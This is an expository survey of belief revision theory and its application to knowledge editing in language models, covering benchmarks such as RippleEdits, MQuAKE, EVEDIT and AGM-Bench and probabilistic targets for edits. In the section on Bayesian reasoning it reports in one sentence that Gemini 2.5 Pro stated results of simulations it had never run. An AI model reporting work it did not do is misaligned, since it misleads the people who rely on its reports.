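Suppose an agent believes that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France, and then learns that the tower is in Italy. Assume that anything in a city is in that city's country, and that nothing is in two countries at once. The agent can drop the belief that the tower is in Paris, or keep it and conclude that Paris is in Italy. Each option gives up one original belief, so counting lost beliefs doesn't favour either, and both results satisfy all six postulates.

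The postulates allow seven results. The new information contradicts $K$, so $K + p$ is inconsistent and implies every sentence. Inclusion therefore rules nothing out, and vacuity doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an equivalent rule, under which the agent may select any non-empty set of the situations in which $p$ is true and believe whatever is true in all of them. There are three such situations here, in which the agent was wrong about only the tower, only Paris, or both, so there are $2^3 - 1 = 7$ possible selections. One selection leads the agent to conclude that both old beliefs were false, which few people would call a minimal change.

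To give up its least valuable beliefs first, an agent must rank its beliefs. Gärdenfors called this ranking epistemic entrenchment. Far more beliefs depend on "Paris is in France" than on which city the tower is in, including beliefs about the Louvre, the French government and the two million residents of Paris. An agent that ranks "Paris is in France" higher for this reason would give up its belief about the tower's city, as most people would expect. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM requires such preferences but gives limited guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts.

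Asking the agent about its beliefs doesn't always reveal the ranking either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy only because he believes she will if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to, even though their beliefs about the party and the vote were exactly the same before the news.

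An editor faces the same problem with a language model. The model may answer "France" when asked which country the tower is in because that statement was common in its training text, or because it combines the tower's city with that city's country. A belief base can represent this difference. It lists only the beliefs an agent holds independently, and any other belief is derived and is lost when its support is removed. If "the tower is in France" is derived from "the tower is in Paris", an edit that moves the tower out of Paris removes both. If the model learned the country separately, the editor needs a reason to remove that belief.

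### Ranking possible worlds

Another way to think about the choice is in terms of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. David Lewis used similarity between worlds to explain statements about what would have happened if things had been different. In 1988, Adam Grove adapted the idea to belief revision by arranging worlds in spheres around those that fit the agent's current beliefs. To revise by $p$, the agent finds the smallest sphere containing at least one world where $p$ is true, and keeps all such worlds in that sphere. Grove proved that this is equivalent to revision by entrenchment. A world where the tower has moved is presumably closer to ours than one where Paris is an Italian city.

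Similarity doesn't always determine a single outcome. Hase and colleagues imagine learning from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The third option is easy to rank lower because it changes two nationalities instead of one, but there is no obvious reason to prefer either of the others. An agent that ranks those two equally keeps both, so "What is Obama's nationality?" has no determined answer, even before considering how probable each answer is. Edits that only deny something often have this effect. For example, learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine the new address.

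A conflict can also depend on an unstated rule. In an example that Almeida and Casals adapt from a textbook, John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. Someone who believes all three infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. Dropping any one of the three beliefs would restore consistency. So would dropping the assumption that compatriots were born in the same country, since Pedro may have moved to Portugal as a child.

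### Choosing the facts held fixed

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes this choice part of the definition of an edit. Let $K$ be what the unedited model knows, $E$ the edit, and $B(X)$ everything that follows from $X$. A model counts as knowing a fact if it gives the right answer with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half. In practice, Liu and colleagues determine what follows from $X$ by putting $X$ in a language model's prompt and checking which answers it gives with high probability. This model can be stronger than the one being edited.

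The editor first chooses the facts held fixed, $K^{E}$, which are old beliefs to keep as premises. Liu and colleagues call them the deduction anchor. Together with the edit, they imply a set of conclusions $B(K^{E} \cup E)$, called the editing boundary. The next step removes every old belief that the boundary contradicts, and the edited knowledge set $K'$ is whatever follows from the remaining beliefs and the edit:

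$$K^{D} = \{p \in K : \neg p \in B(K^{E} \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = B\big((K \setminus K^{D}) \cup E\big).$$

For the result to be consistent, nothing that follows from the surviving beliefs may contradict the boundary.

Suppose a small model has only three beliefs: the tower is in Paris, the tower is in France, and Rome is in Italy. An edit then places the tower in Rome. If the editor keeps "Rome is in Italy", the boundary includes "the tower is in Italy", and the editor must remove both old beliefs about the tower. If the editor keeps "the tower is in France", the boundary includes "Rome is in France", and the editor must remove the beliefs that the tower is in Paris and that Rome is in Italy. Both resulting sets of beliefs are consistent.

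Liu and colleagues prove that two simple ways of avoiding the choice fail. One is to hold nothing fixed. The edit alone contradicts "the tower is in Paris", so that belief is removed. It doesn't contradict "the tower is in France" or "Rome is in Italy" taken separately, so both stay. But together they contradict the edit, so the edited set is inconsistent. In classical logic an inconsistent set implies every sentence, which Liu and colleagues call knowledge explosion.

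The other is to hold fixed every old belief that is compatible with the edit. "The tower is in France" is compatible, since the edit doesn't specify which country Rome is in. "Rome is in Italy" is compatible too. Holding both fixed puts the tower in France and, because it is in Rome, also in Italy, so the boundary itself now contains a contradiction. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same problem by moving the tower to Tokyo.

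Taken literally, their definitions don't produce an explosion in this second case. An inconsistent boundary contains the negation of every old belief, so the rule removes them all and leaves only what follows from the edit. That result is still useless, but the proof that the edited set explodes doesn't apply, because the proof assumes that the facts held fixed survive the edit.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a workable set of fixed facts always exists for edits of this kind. Their proof takes the old beliefs in some order and keeps each one that is compatible with the edit and with the beliefs already kept. The tower moves to Italy if "Rome is in Italy" comes first, but Rome moves to France if "the tower is in France" does. The editor can therefore choose between orders, but the proof gives no reason to prefer one, which entrenchment was supposed to provide.

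To look for these problems in real models, Liu and colleagues told each model that city A was near city B, which was in a different country, and asked which country A was in. The model's probability for its top answer fell, and the drop seemed larger in models that reasoned better. This is weak evidence of an explosion, because the statements were in the prompt and the weights stayed the same. The statements also don't strictly contradict anything, since nearby cities can be in different countries. And a person who trusted a report that Paris was near Tokyo would also have good reason to be less sure about geography.

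### Replacing the triple with an event

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues replace each triple with a description of an event, which is supposed to make clear which facts are held fixed. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to discard CounterFact edits that could not happen as future events and to write descriptions for the remaining 15,157. In one description, Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and is preparing a solo concert for 2025. A triple linking Yasuda to the piano would leave out the violin and the dates.

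For each of 500 events, GPT-3.5 also wrote five questions, one of which could not be answered from the event's description. For example, one asks how many hours a day Yasuda practised, and the desired response is "I don't know". This is a useful addition to earlier tests because a model can be marked correct on a question whose answer is undetermined.

Liu and colleagues also propose a training method, Self-Edit. The unedited model writes questions about a description and answers them with the description in its context. They then train the model to recite the description before answering. The table gives factual consistency scores, from 0 to 1, that an automatic evaluator assigned to LLaMA2-7B-Chat after an edit with one event. ROME and GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook, received the event as several triples.

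| Method | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.270 |
| GRACE (better setting) | 0.441 | 0.317 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.403 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.405 |

Putting the description in the prompt worked best for a single event, but with 59 descriptions at once, this method's score on answerable questions fell to 0.495, below Self-Edit's 0.523. Self-Edit was poor at recognising unanswerable questions. Its F1 score was 0.31, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it caught with the share of its "I don't know" replies that were right. One in five questions was unanswerable, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 0.33.

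LLaMA2-7B-Chat was also more certain of its answers when given descriptions than when given bare facts. Most of the extra certainty could come from the extra text, since GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from the descriptions, but the advantage remained when GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from the triples alone. A confident answer can still be wrong. In one sample of Self-Edit's training data, the model's answer is that Yasuda played the violin professionally for 10 years. The description gives no such figure, so the right answer was "I don't know".

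A description settles the questions it answers, but for a false fact someone has to invent the event, and different events lead to different answers. One writer could have engineers move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Another could also add a treaty that makes Rome part of France, so the tower would still be in France. In EVEDIT, GPT-3.5 generates the event and then also determines which questions the description leaves open, so the person requesting the edit may not know how the ambiguity was resolved.

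The objection is much weaker for real news, where an actual report can replace the invented one, as with Li and colleagues' stories. Even then, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a description with too little detail leaves ambiguities. They also mention having people write out the facts held fixed, though they did not try this. A line such as "Rome remains in Italy" would be less natural than a news story, but anyone checking the edit could see which facts were held fixed and object to the choice.

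### What RippleEdits holds fixed

Before EVEDIT, benchmark designers had made many such choices without stating them. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark built from Wikidata. It uses "ripple effect" to mean any further change that an edit requires, but *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues) uses the term for unwanted side effects.

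RippleEdits has six criteria, four for answers that should change and two for answers that should not. Cohen and colleagues illustrate them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Answer expected after the edit | What the answer holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | If A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling |
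| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of Paisley Park Records' founder include Carminowe | Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | Both names refer to one person |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Prince's existing siblings |
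| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | Relations that don't depend on siblings |

The last row depends on a list written by Cohen and colleagues. For each of 54 relations, the list gives the other relations that depend on it and rules for working out the new answers. Their example for siblings is that the mother of a person's sibling is also that person's mother. By this rule, the edit could change Prince's mother to Carminowe's mother. Yet they also use Prince's mother as their example of a fact that the edit must not change.

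The edit is compatible with either answer. Prince's mother might have had another son, or Carminowe's mother might also be Prince's. The two might also be half-brothers who share only a father, in which case neither mother changes and the rule is wrong. A benchmark needs to specify one of these possibilities or mark the question as undetermined.

Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of the test questions by hand and found all of them sound. But they counted a question as sound if it suited the type of thing it was about, which rules out "The capital of Hillary Clinton is". They did not check whether the expected answer followed from the edit.

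To answer a two-step question, RippleEdits looks up facts about the new object in Wikidata and uses them in place of the model's earlier answers about the subject. If the tower moves to Rome, this procedure keeps Rome in Italy and puts the tower in Italy too. This avoids the contradiction, but the code that generates the answers determines which facts to keep. Liu and colleagues are therefore not quite right to cite RippleEdits as an example of holding fixed everything compatible with the edit.

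Editing methods did badly on the original tests. Across the models, ROME, MEMIT and MEND had average scores between 38 and 66 percent, even though the evaluation included only successful edits and questions the model could answer beforehand. A simpler method, which left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, did better. With this prompt, GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 percent on the three parts of the benchmark.

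For edits about popular subjects, GPT-3 scored only 31 percent on logical generalization, compared with 86 percent on the first kind of composition. It declined to answer 49 of a sample of 100 logical generalization questions, which Cohen and colleagues suggest explains the low score. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes. But these questions depend the most on the hand-written rules, and if a rule such as the one about mothers doesn't hold, declining is the better answer. Both kinds of refusal count as failures in the score.

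A model's answer to a test question can be clearly wrong even when the answer key is doubtful. In an example from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's nationality to Syrian. When asked what language he mainly speaks, the model answers "Syria", which is wrong under any interpretation because Syria isn't a language. The paper gives Arabic as the correct answer. This assumes that DiCaprio grew up in Syria, or at least that nationality determines language. If he had only acquired Syrian citizenship, he would still mainly speak English.

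### Chains of facts in MQuAKE

Longer chains rely on more unstated premises. In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on multi-hop questions, which require combining two to four facts. For example, changing the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak should also change the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" They drew chains of facts from Wikidata and kept only those in which GPT-J could recall each fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered at least one correctly.

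The counterfactual part of the benchmark contains 9,218 chains with one to four false edits each, and the other part contains 1,868 chains affected by real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. Most published results for the counterfactual part use a subset of 3,000 chains, which Zhong and colleagues corrected in September 2024 because some of its edits conflicted with one another.

In one counterfactual item, two edits make James Watt, the eighteenth-century engineer, the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the answer was Emeryville, California, because the film's creator was Andrew Stanton and his employer, Pixar, is based there. The expected new answer is Beijing, because Wikidata lists the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer.

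This answer depends on keeping Watt's employer fixed and giving up the belief that *WALL-E*'s creator worked for Pixar. It would be just as consistent to keep that belief and infer that Watt worked at Pixar, in which case the answer is still Emeryville. Most people would find it hard to say which of these worlds is closer to ours. The rule that facts about the new object stay fixed gives every chain a definite answer. It works well for Sunak's marriage, but for Watt it is a convention that isn't in the edit request.

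These are the original results for GPT-J on the counterfactual part, in percent. The last column shows results when the model was prompted to reason step by step.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (old answers) | n/a | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

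Ambiguous items like the one about Watt can't explain all of this failure. On the real changes, where the answers are much less open to dispute, a model edited with ROME recalled every edited fact but correctly answered only 0.3 percent of the multi-hop questions that depended on those facts, or 11.3 percent when it reasoned step by step.

Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits in a searchable memory. The model splits a question into steps, answers each one, and checks the answer against the most relevant stored edit. With GPT-J, MeLLo scored 38.9 percent on the counterfactual part of the benchmark and 85.9 percent on the real changes. With GPT-3.5, it scored 52.1 and 91.1 percent. These good results are partly due to MeLLo changing an intermediate answer only if a stored edit contradicts it, because the benchmark's answer key uses the same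 rule.

### Consequence tests in 2026

Newer methods do better on both benchmarks. Li and colleagues' CODE outperformed the 2023 methods on MQuAKE, but its invented news stories gave it more material than those methods had.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to RippleEdits with newer editing methods in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They first tested five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed. But the edited models also lost 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. A method can therefore appear to spread an edit well partly because it changes many facts.

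Their own method, JNO, plans the new stored values for an edit and its related facts together, before changing any weights. It favours similar values for closely related facts and limits changes that would affect facts that should stay the same. If the planned values don't produce the intended answers, JNO does not apply the edit. The results below are percentages for LLaMA3 8B on edits about popular subjects.

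| Method | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 62.5 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

JNO refused 3.7 percent of the requests, but the scores include those refusals, and the method also beat its rivals when it accepted every edit. The results aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because Huang and colleagues gave every method a set of related facts along with each edit, including some that should change. An editor that receives both "the tower is in Rome" and "the tower is in Italy" doesn't have to infer the second from the first. The scores therefore mainly measure how well a method carries out a more complete specification, rather than whether it can work out the consequences alone.

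Supplying the consequences may make for a more useful test for someone who needs a reliable edit, because it makes the editor's choices explicit and lets people check them. Huang and colleagues reviewed up to three related facts of each kind for 200 RippleEdits requests. They judged 95.1 percent of the facts marked for change to be correct, and 92.5 percent of the sets to be free of errors and conflicts.

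### Revising beliefs in the prompt

Other researchers test belief revision by stating the beliefs in the prompt. *AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 2,400 artificial scenarios in which a model must revise given beliefs in response to new information. It tests Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality, and replaces Closure with Preservation, which it describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs. It also includes postulates for repeated revision.

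All seven models usually met Success and Consistency, meaning that they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, so their revisions went beyond what the new information required. Over several revisions, they kept some information that had been withdrawn and dropped some beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Compared with ordinary chat models, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, did better on single revisions but got worse faster when revisions were repeated.

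The violations of Preservation are real faults, but the classical postulates don't forbid all of them. When new information contradicts $K$, an agent can satisfy all six postulates and still lose an unrelated belief, for the same reason that the tower example has seven permitted results. The benchmark is right to be stricter about such losses, since hardly anyone would want news about a tower to change a model's beliefs about Shakespeare.

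The earlier paper *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) found a similar tension in tests of about 30 models. Those good at changing a conclusion often did worse when they should have kept it. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) changed one premise of a logic problem at a time and asked small models the same question again. Qwen3-1.7B got every case right when the new premise supported the conclusion, but failed every time a premise was removed or a new one defeated the conclusion. This model was tested on only 30 problems, so the exact rates could easily change, but the pattern suggests that adding a belief is easier than withdrawing one that has lost its support.

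These results bear only indirectly on edits to the weights. In a prompt, the model can read both the old beliefs and the new information and reason about how they fit together. ROME instead calculates a new value for one stored fact without checking for conflicts with other beliefs. A model could therefore revise stated beliefs perfectly and still give inconsistent answers after a weight edit. The test designer also knows which beliefs the prompt contains, but nobody has a full list of a trained model's beliefs or of how they depend on each other.

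The findings are more directly relevant to methods that supply new facts as context, such as MeLLo, because the model then has to revise its answers while reading. They also matter for benchmarks in which one model decides what follows from an edit, as GPT-3.5 does in EVEDIT. If that model tends to give up unrelated beliefs, the benchmark will mark an edited model wrong for correctly keeping those beliefs.

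## Setting probabilities for what only probably follows

Most consequences of a fact are only likely. Someone who trained at a school of architecture is probably an architect, but may have become a teacher or a film director. An edit that changes a person's school to a school of architecture should therefore make "architect" more likely without making it certain. Holding more facts fixed doesn't help, because logic yields only conclusions that must be true if the premises are. The editor needs a target credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability.

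The usual standard for credences is Bayesian. An agent starts with a prior probability $P(H)$ for a hypothesis $H$, observes some evidence $E$, and moves to the posterior probability

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The likelihood $P(E \mid H)$ is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. One argument for following the rules of probability is that agents who break them will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The agent will pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together always return exactly 1. This argument rules out inconsistent credences, but agents with consistent credences can still disagree.

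### The raven paradox

In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel described a puzzle that shows how far such disagreement can go. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple fits the second sentence, so it seems to support the first too, although nobody would study the colour of ravens by looking at apples.

Hase and colleagues explain that the apple's weight as evidence depends on how many objects the observer has yet to see. Suppose two agents each give a probability of 0.5 to "all ravens are black". Each thinks that if this is false, there is exactly one green raven among the $N$ objects still unseen, and that all the others are green apples. They pick one of these objects at random and see a green apple. Bayes' rule gives

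$$P(\text{all ravens are black} \mid \text{apple}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{N-1}{N}} = \frac{N}{2N-1}.$$

Two agents who start with credence 0.5 that all ravens are black can see the same apple and correctly update by different amounts. An agent who believes the apple was the last unseen object becomes certain that all ravens are black, while one who believes there were 1,000 unseen objects moves only to 0.50025.

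The same thing can happen with a model edit. Suppose two models learn that a person attended a certain school. Most of the school's graduates were architects in one model's training text, but few were in the other's. The two models should then assign different probabilities to the person being an architect. A grader who doesn't know what a model believed beforehand can't tell whether a surprising answer is a faulty revision or a reasonable conclusion from unusual background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had taken these beliefs into account. They recommend measuring them, either by asking the model or by reading them from its internal states.

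Another option is to grade a model against its own credences. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with statements such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen", and with evidence such as a preference for social observers. For two candidate answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, they compared

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

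Every probability comes from the model being tested, and for a Bayesian agent the two quantities are equal. The correlation between them rose with model size, reaching 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen model. But all the models changed their credences too little, and even that Qwen model changed them only about half as much as its own likelihoods implied. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models followed Bayesian norms for confirming evidence but not for disconfirming or irrelevant evidence.

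Self-consistency is a fair test of reasoning because it doesn't penalise a model for unusual background beliefs, but for the same reason it is a poor test of whether an edit produced accurate answers. For example, a model that believed most graduates of a school were astronauts could update in a way fully consistent with that belief and still be wrong about nearly all of them.

### An artificial world with known probabilities

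Hase and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown background beliefs by training a small model on text they generated themselves. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, along with ten relations, which they arranged in five pairs. In each pair, an "upstream" fact affects the probability of a "downstream" one. Place of education affects occupation, place of birth affects citizenship, playing position affects team, sport affects time zone, and an entity's type affects its country.

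The text consists of short, formulaic sentences, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". It is deliberately noisy, in that each fact appears in ten sentences, of which at least six name the main answer and the rest may name others. Further sentences label these statements true or false, or combine them with "and", "or" and "not". About 20 percent of the facts depend on a known upstream fact, and a model can only memorise the rest. The corpus covers 100,000 facts in 204 million tokens (words or word fragments). Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter model on it for about five passes, after which the model could recall more than 90 percent of the facts.

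The answer key comes from a Bayesian agent that learns from the same corpus by counting. Statisticians call it a Categorical-Dirichlet model. Every possible answer starts with a count of 1, and each sentence that names an answer adds 1 to its count. If $n_o$ sentences give the object $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$, the agent's credence is

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}.$$

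For a downstream relation $r_d$, the agent averages over the possible upstream facts:

$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u).$$

For example, to predict how likely someone is to have a given occupation, it multiplies the share of each school's graduates who have that occupation by the probability that the person went to that school, then adds up the results.

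The agent receives an edit request as a batch of new observations, and the number of observations is the request's evidence weight. This weight is either 1,000 or the smallest number that raises the new answer's probability to at least 0.95. Hase and colleagues used the second option for their published results. Ordinary edit requests come with no evidence weight. The benchmark has 5,000 test cases. Half of the requests repeat what the corpus already stated, and half contradict it.

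An example with invented numbers shows how the agent works. Suppose there are ten possible schools, and ten sentences all name the same one for a certain person. That school has a count of 11 and the other nine have a count of 1 each, so their probabilities are $11/20 = 0.55$ and $1/20 = 0.05$. An edit now names one of the other nine. With evidence weight $w$, its probability becomes $(1+w)/(20+w)$, which reaches 0.95 at $w = 360$, since $361/380 = 0.95$. If 70 percent of the new school's graduates are architects, compared with 5 percent elsewhere, the probability of "architect" rises from

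$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0825$$

to

$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.6675.$$

Other weights give other targets.

| Evidence weight | New school | Architect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the edit) | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.288 |
| 360 | 0.950 | 0.668 |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.688 |

At weight 10, the evidence for the new school only equals the evidence for the old one, and the person is probably not an architect. At weight 360, "architect" is the right top answer, so a test that checks only the top answer would pass a model that gave it a probability of 0.99, even though that is about 0.32 too high.

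### How the edited model compared

Hase and colleagues edited the model with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the existing weights. Their version is very similar to ROME and changes the same kind of weight matrix. The table gives results for all requests and, separately, for those where the Bayesian agent's top answer to the downstream question changes. Accuracy is how often the model's answer matches the agent's, and error is the average gap between their probabilities.

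| Requests | Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Edited fact | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| All | Downstream fact | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Downstream answer changes | Edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Downstream answer changes | Downstream fact | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

When the downstream answer should have changed, the edited model gave the requested fact every time but got only 1 percent of the downstream facts right. One edit assigned the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not change accordingly.

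A model that kept all its old answers would show almost the same fall from 0.97 to 0.01, because the agent's answers changed. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the edits damaged the model's knowledge of occupations. The error of 0.59 fits this explanation too, since a model that left "architect" at 0.0825 in the invented example would be 0.585 below the target.

The edits also failed to carry over to a different form of the same sentence. After learning to complete "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university, the model still did not label the full sentence as true. Across all requests, the average gap between the probability of the completion and the probability of the "true" label grew from 0.40 to 0.52. Answers about other people hardly changed, so a standard locality test would not have detected these failures.

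In 2024, Hase and colleagues tested one editing method on one very small model, and they note that a larger model might do better. Models have since improved a great deal at Bayesian reasoning when the evidence is in the prompt. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented protein-classification problems that included a prior and the probabilities of each experimental result. They fixed the prior because the rational posterior is "only well-defined relative to a prior".

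Without written-out reasoning, every model's final probability for the correct answer was at least 30 points below a Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent open models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the agent's performance. On harder problems with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. Once it had access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the agent.

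A model that can calculate a posterior could help write the answer key for an edit, though someone still has to supply the prior and the likelihoods. This ability doesn't show that a change to the model's weights will also change related credences. These models also did badly when they had to answer immediately, as editing tests usually require.

Filbry and colleagues also found that when they asked related questions in separate conversations, the probabilities broke a basic rule in more than half the cases for nearly every model and rule they tested. Within a single conversation, Gemma-4-31B broke a rule in only one of 30 cases. An edited model tested one question at a time may therefore look inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the edit, so a fair test would ask the unedited model the same questions.

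Training on a Bayesian agent's answers may help. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. One learned from the user's true choices and the other from a Bayesian agent's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong. The second matched the agent's recommendations 84 percent of the time, and the first 69 percent. An editing method could similarly use credences as training targets, but recommending flights is very different from editing facts stored in a model's weights.

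### Asking people for the probabilities

Outside an artificial world, good target probabilities are hard to get from people, the obvious source. Hase and colleagues imagine that scientists discover a new species and an editor teaches a model that it is a vertebrate. Most people don't know enough zoology to say what probability the model should now give to the species being venomous. Experts may reasonably disagree, since nobody knows what undiscovered species are like, and people are often bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty.

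Combining the experts' answers is also difficult. If half say 0.05 and half say 0.60, the average is 0.325, which none of them believes. A majority vote on "venomous or not" would lose even more information. For some questions an editor could count cases instead, as the Bayesian agent does, but the result depends on the comparison group. The share of venomous species among all vertebrates will differ from the share among snakes, or among vertebrates from the same habitat.

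An editor could also keep the whole range of human answers. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) does this with an editing method called SoftEdit. Each edit request contains a question, several answers and a target probability for each answer. An ordinary edit is the special case in which one answer has a target of 1. SoftEdit learns a small weight change for each request and applies it only when a new question is close enough to the edited one.

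Qiu and colleagues took their target probabilities from the votes of people who had answered the same question. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions it originally got wrong. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the targets.

| Method | Edited question | Rewordings | Similar questions with other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning on the most popular answer | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
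| Fine-tuning on all the answers | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| SoftEdit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

An editor can therefore install a chosen set of probabilities fairly accurately, at least for the edited question. But the share of people who give an answer is not a credence. If ten zoologists each thought there was a 30 percent chance that the new species was venomous, all ten would vote "not venomous". A target for "venomous" based on those votes would be 0, which none of them believes. Asking each zoologist for a probability would avoid this mistake, but there would still be the problem of how to combine their answers.

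### Token probabilities and words

SoftEdit changes the probabilities of the model's output tokens, but a model can also express uncertainty in words. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that is 80 percent confident that Beyoncé's latest album is "Cowboy Carter". It could give that answer a probability of 0.8, or it could always output "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it", in which case the probability of the words "Cowboy Carter" is 1.

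An editor who wants to raise the model's confidence to 95 percent must choose between these two channels. Setting the probability of "Cowboy Carter" to 0.95 doesn't control any statement of confidence that follows. Training the model to add "I am 95% sure" makes the album title itself certain, so anyone who reads only the token probabilities will think the model is overconfident. Hase and colleagues say it is unclear which channel reflects a chatbot's actual credence, because training on human feedback encourages models to express uncertainty in words or not at all.

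For a chatbot, the choice also affects what users read. Suppose the target for "architect" is 0.67 and the model samples its answers from its token probabilities. About a third of users would then get a different occupation, stated without any doubt. If the model instead answers "probably an architect", every user sees the same answer and that it is uncertain. Expressing uncertainty in words is therefore better for most conversations, though token probabilities are easier to compare with a numerical target.

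Researchers have started to connect a model's numerical confidence with the wording of its answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) points out that correcting a confidence score leaves the wording of the answer unchanged, and adds a step that rewrites the answer with suitable hedges. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) starts from the wording. It inserts "possibly", "certainly" or "I'm x% confident that" into factual statements and tests how this affects the model's accuracy and calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. An evaluation of edits could use both ideas to check whether the model's numerical confidence and wording agree before and after the change.

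Ordinary edits affect a model's confidence, whether or not the editor intends it. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. After successful edits, the probability of the new answer to a reworded prompt was usually lower than the rate at which the model gave that answer. They suggest this is because an editing method can stop once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives. Whether the result is a fault depends on the intended credence, which the edit request doesn't specify. Their accuracy figure counts the requested answer as correct even when it is false, as when an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen.

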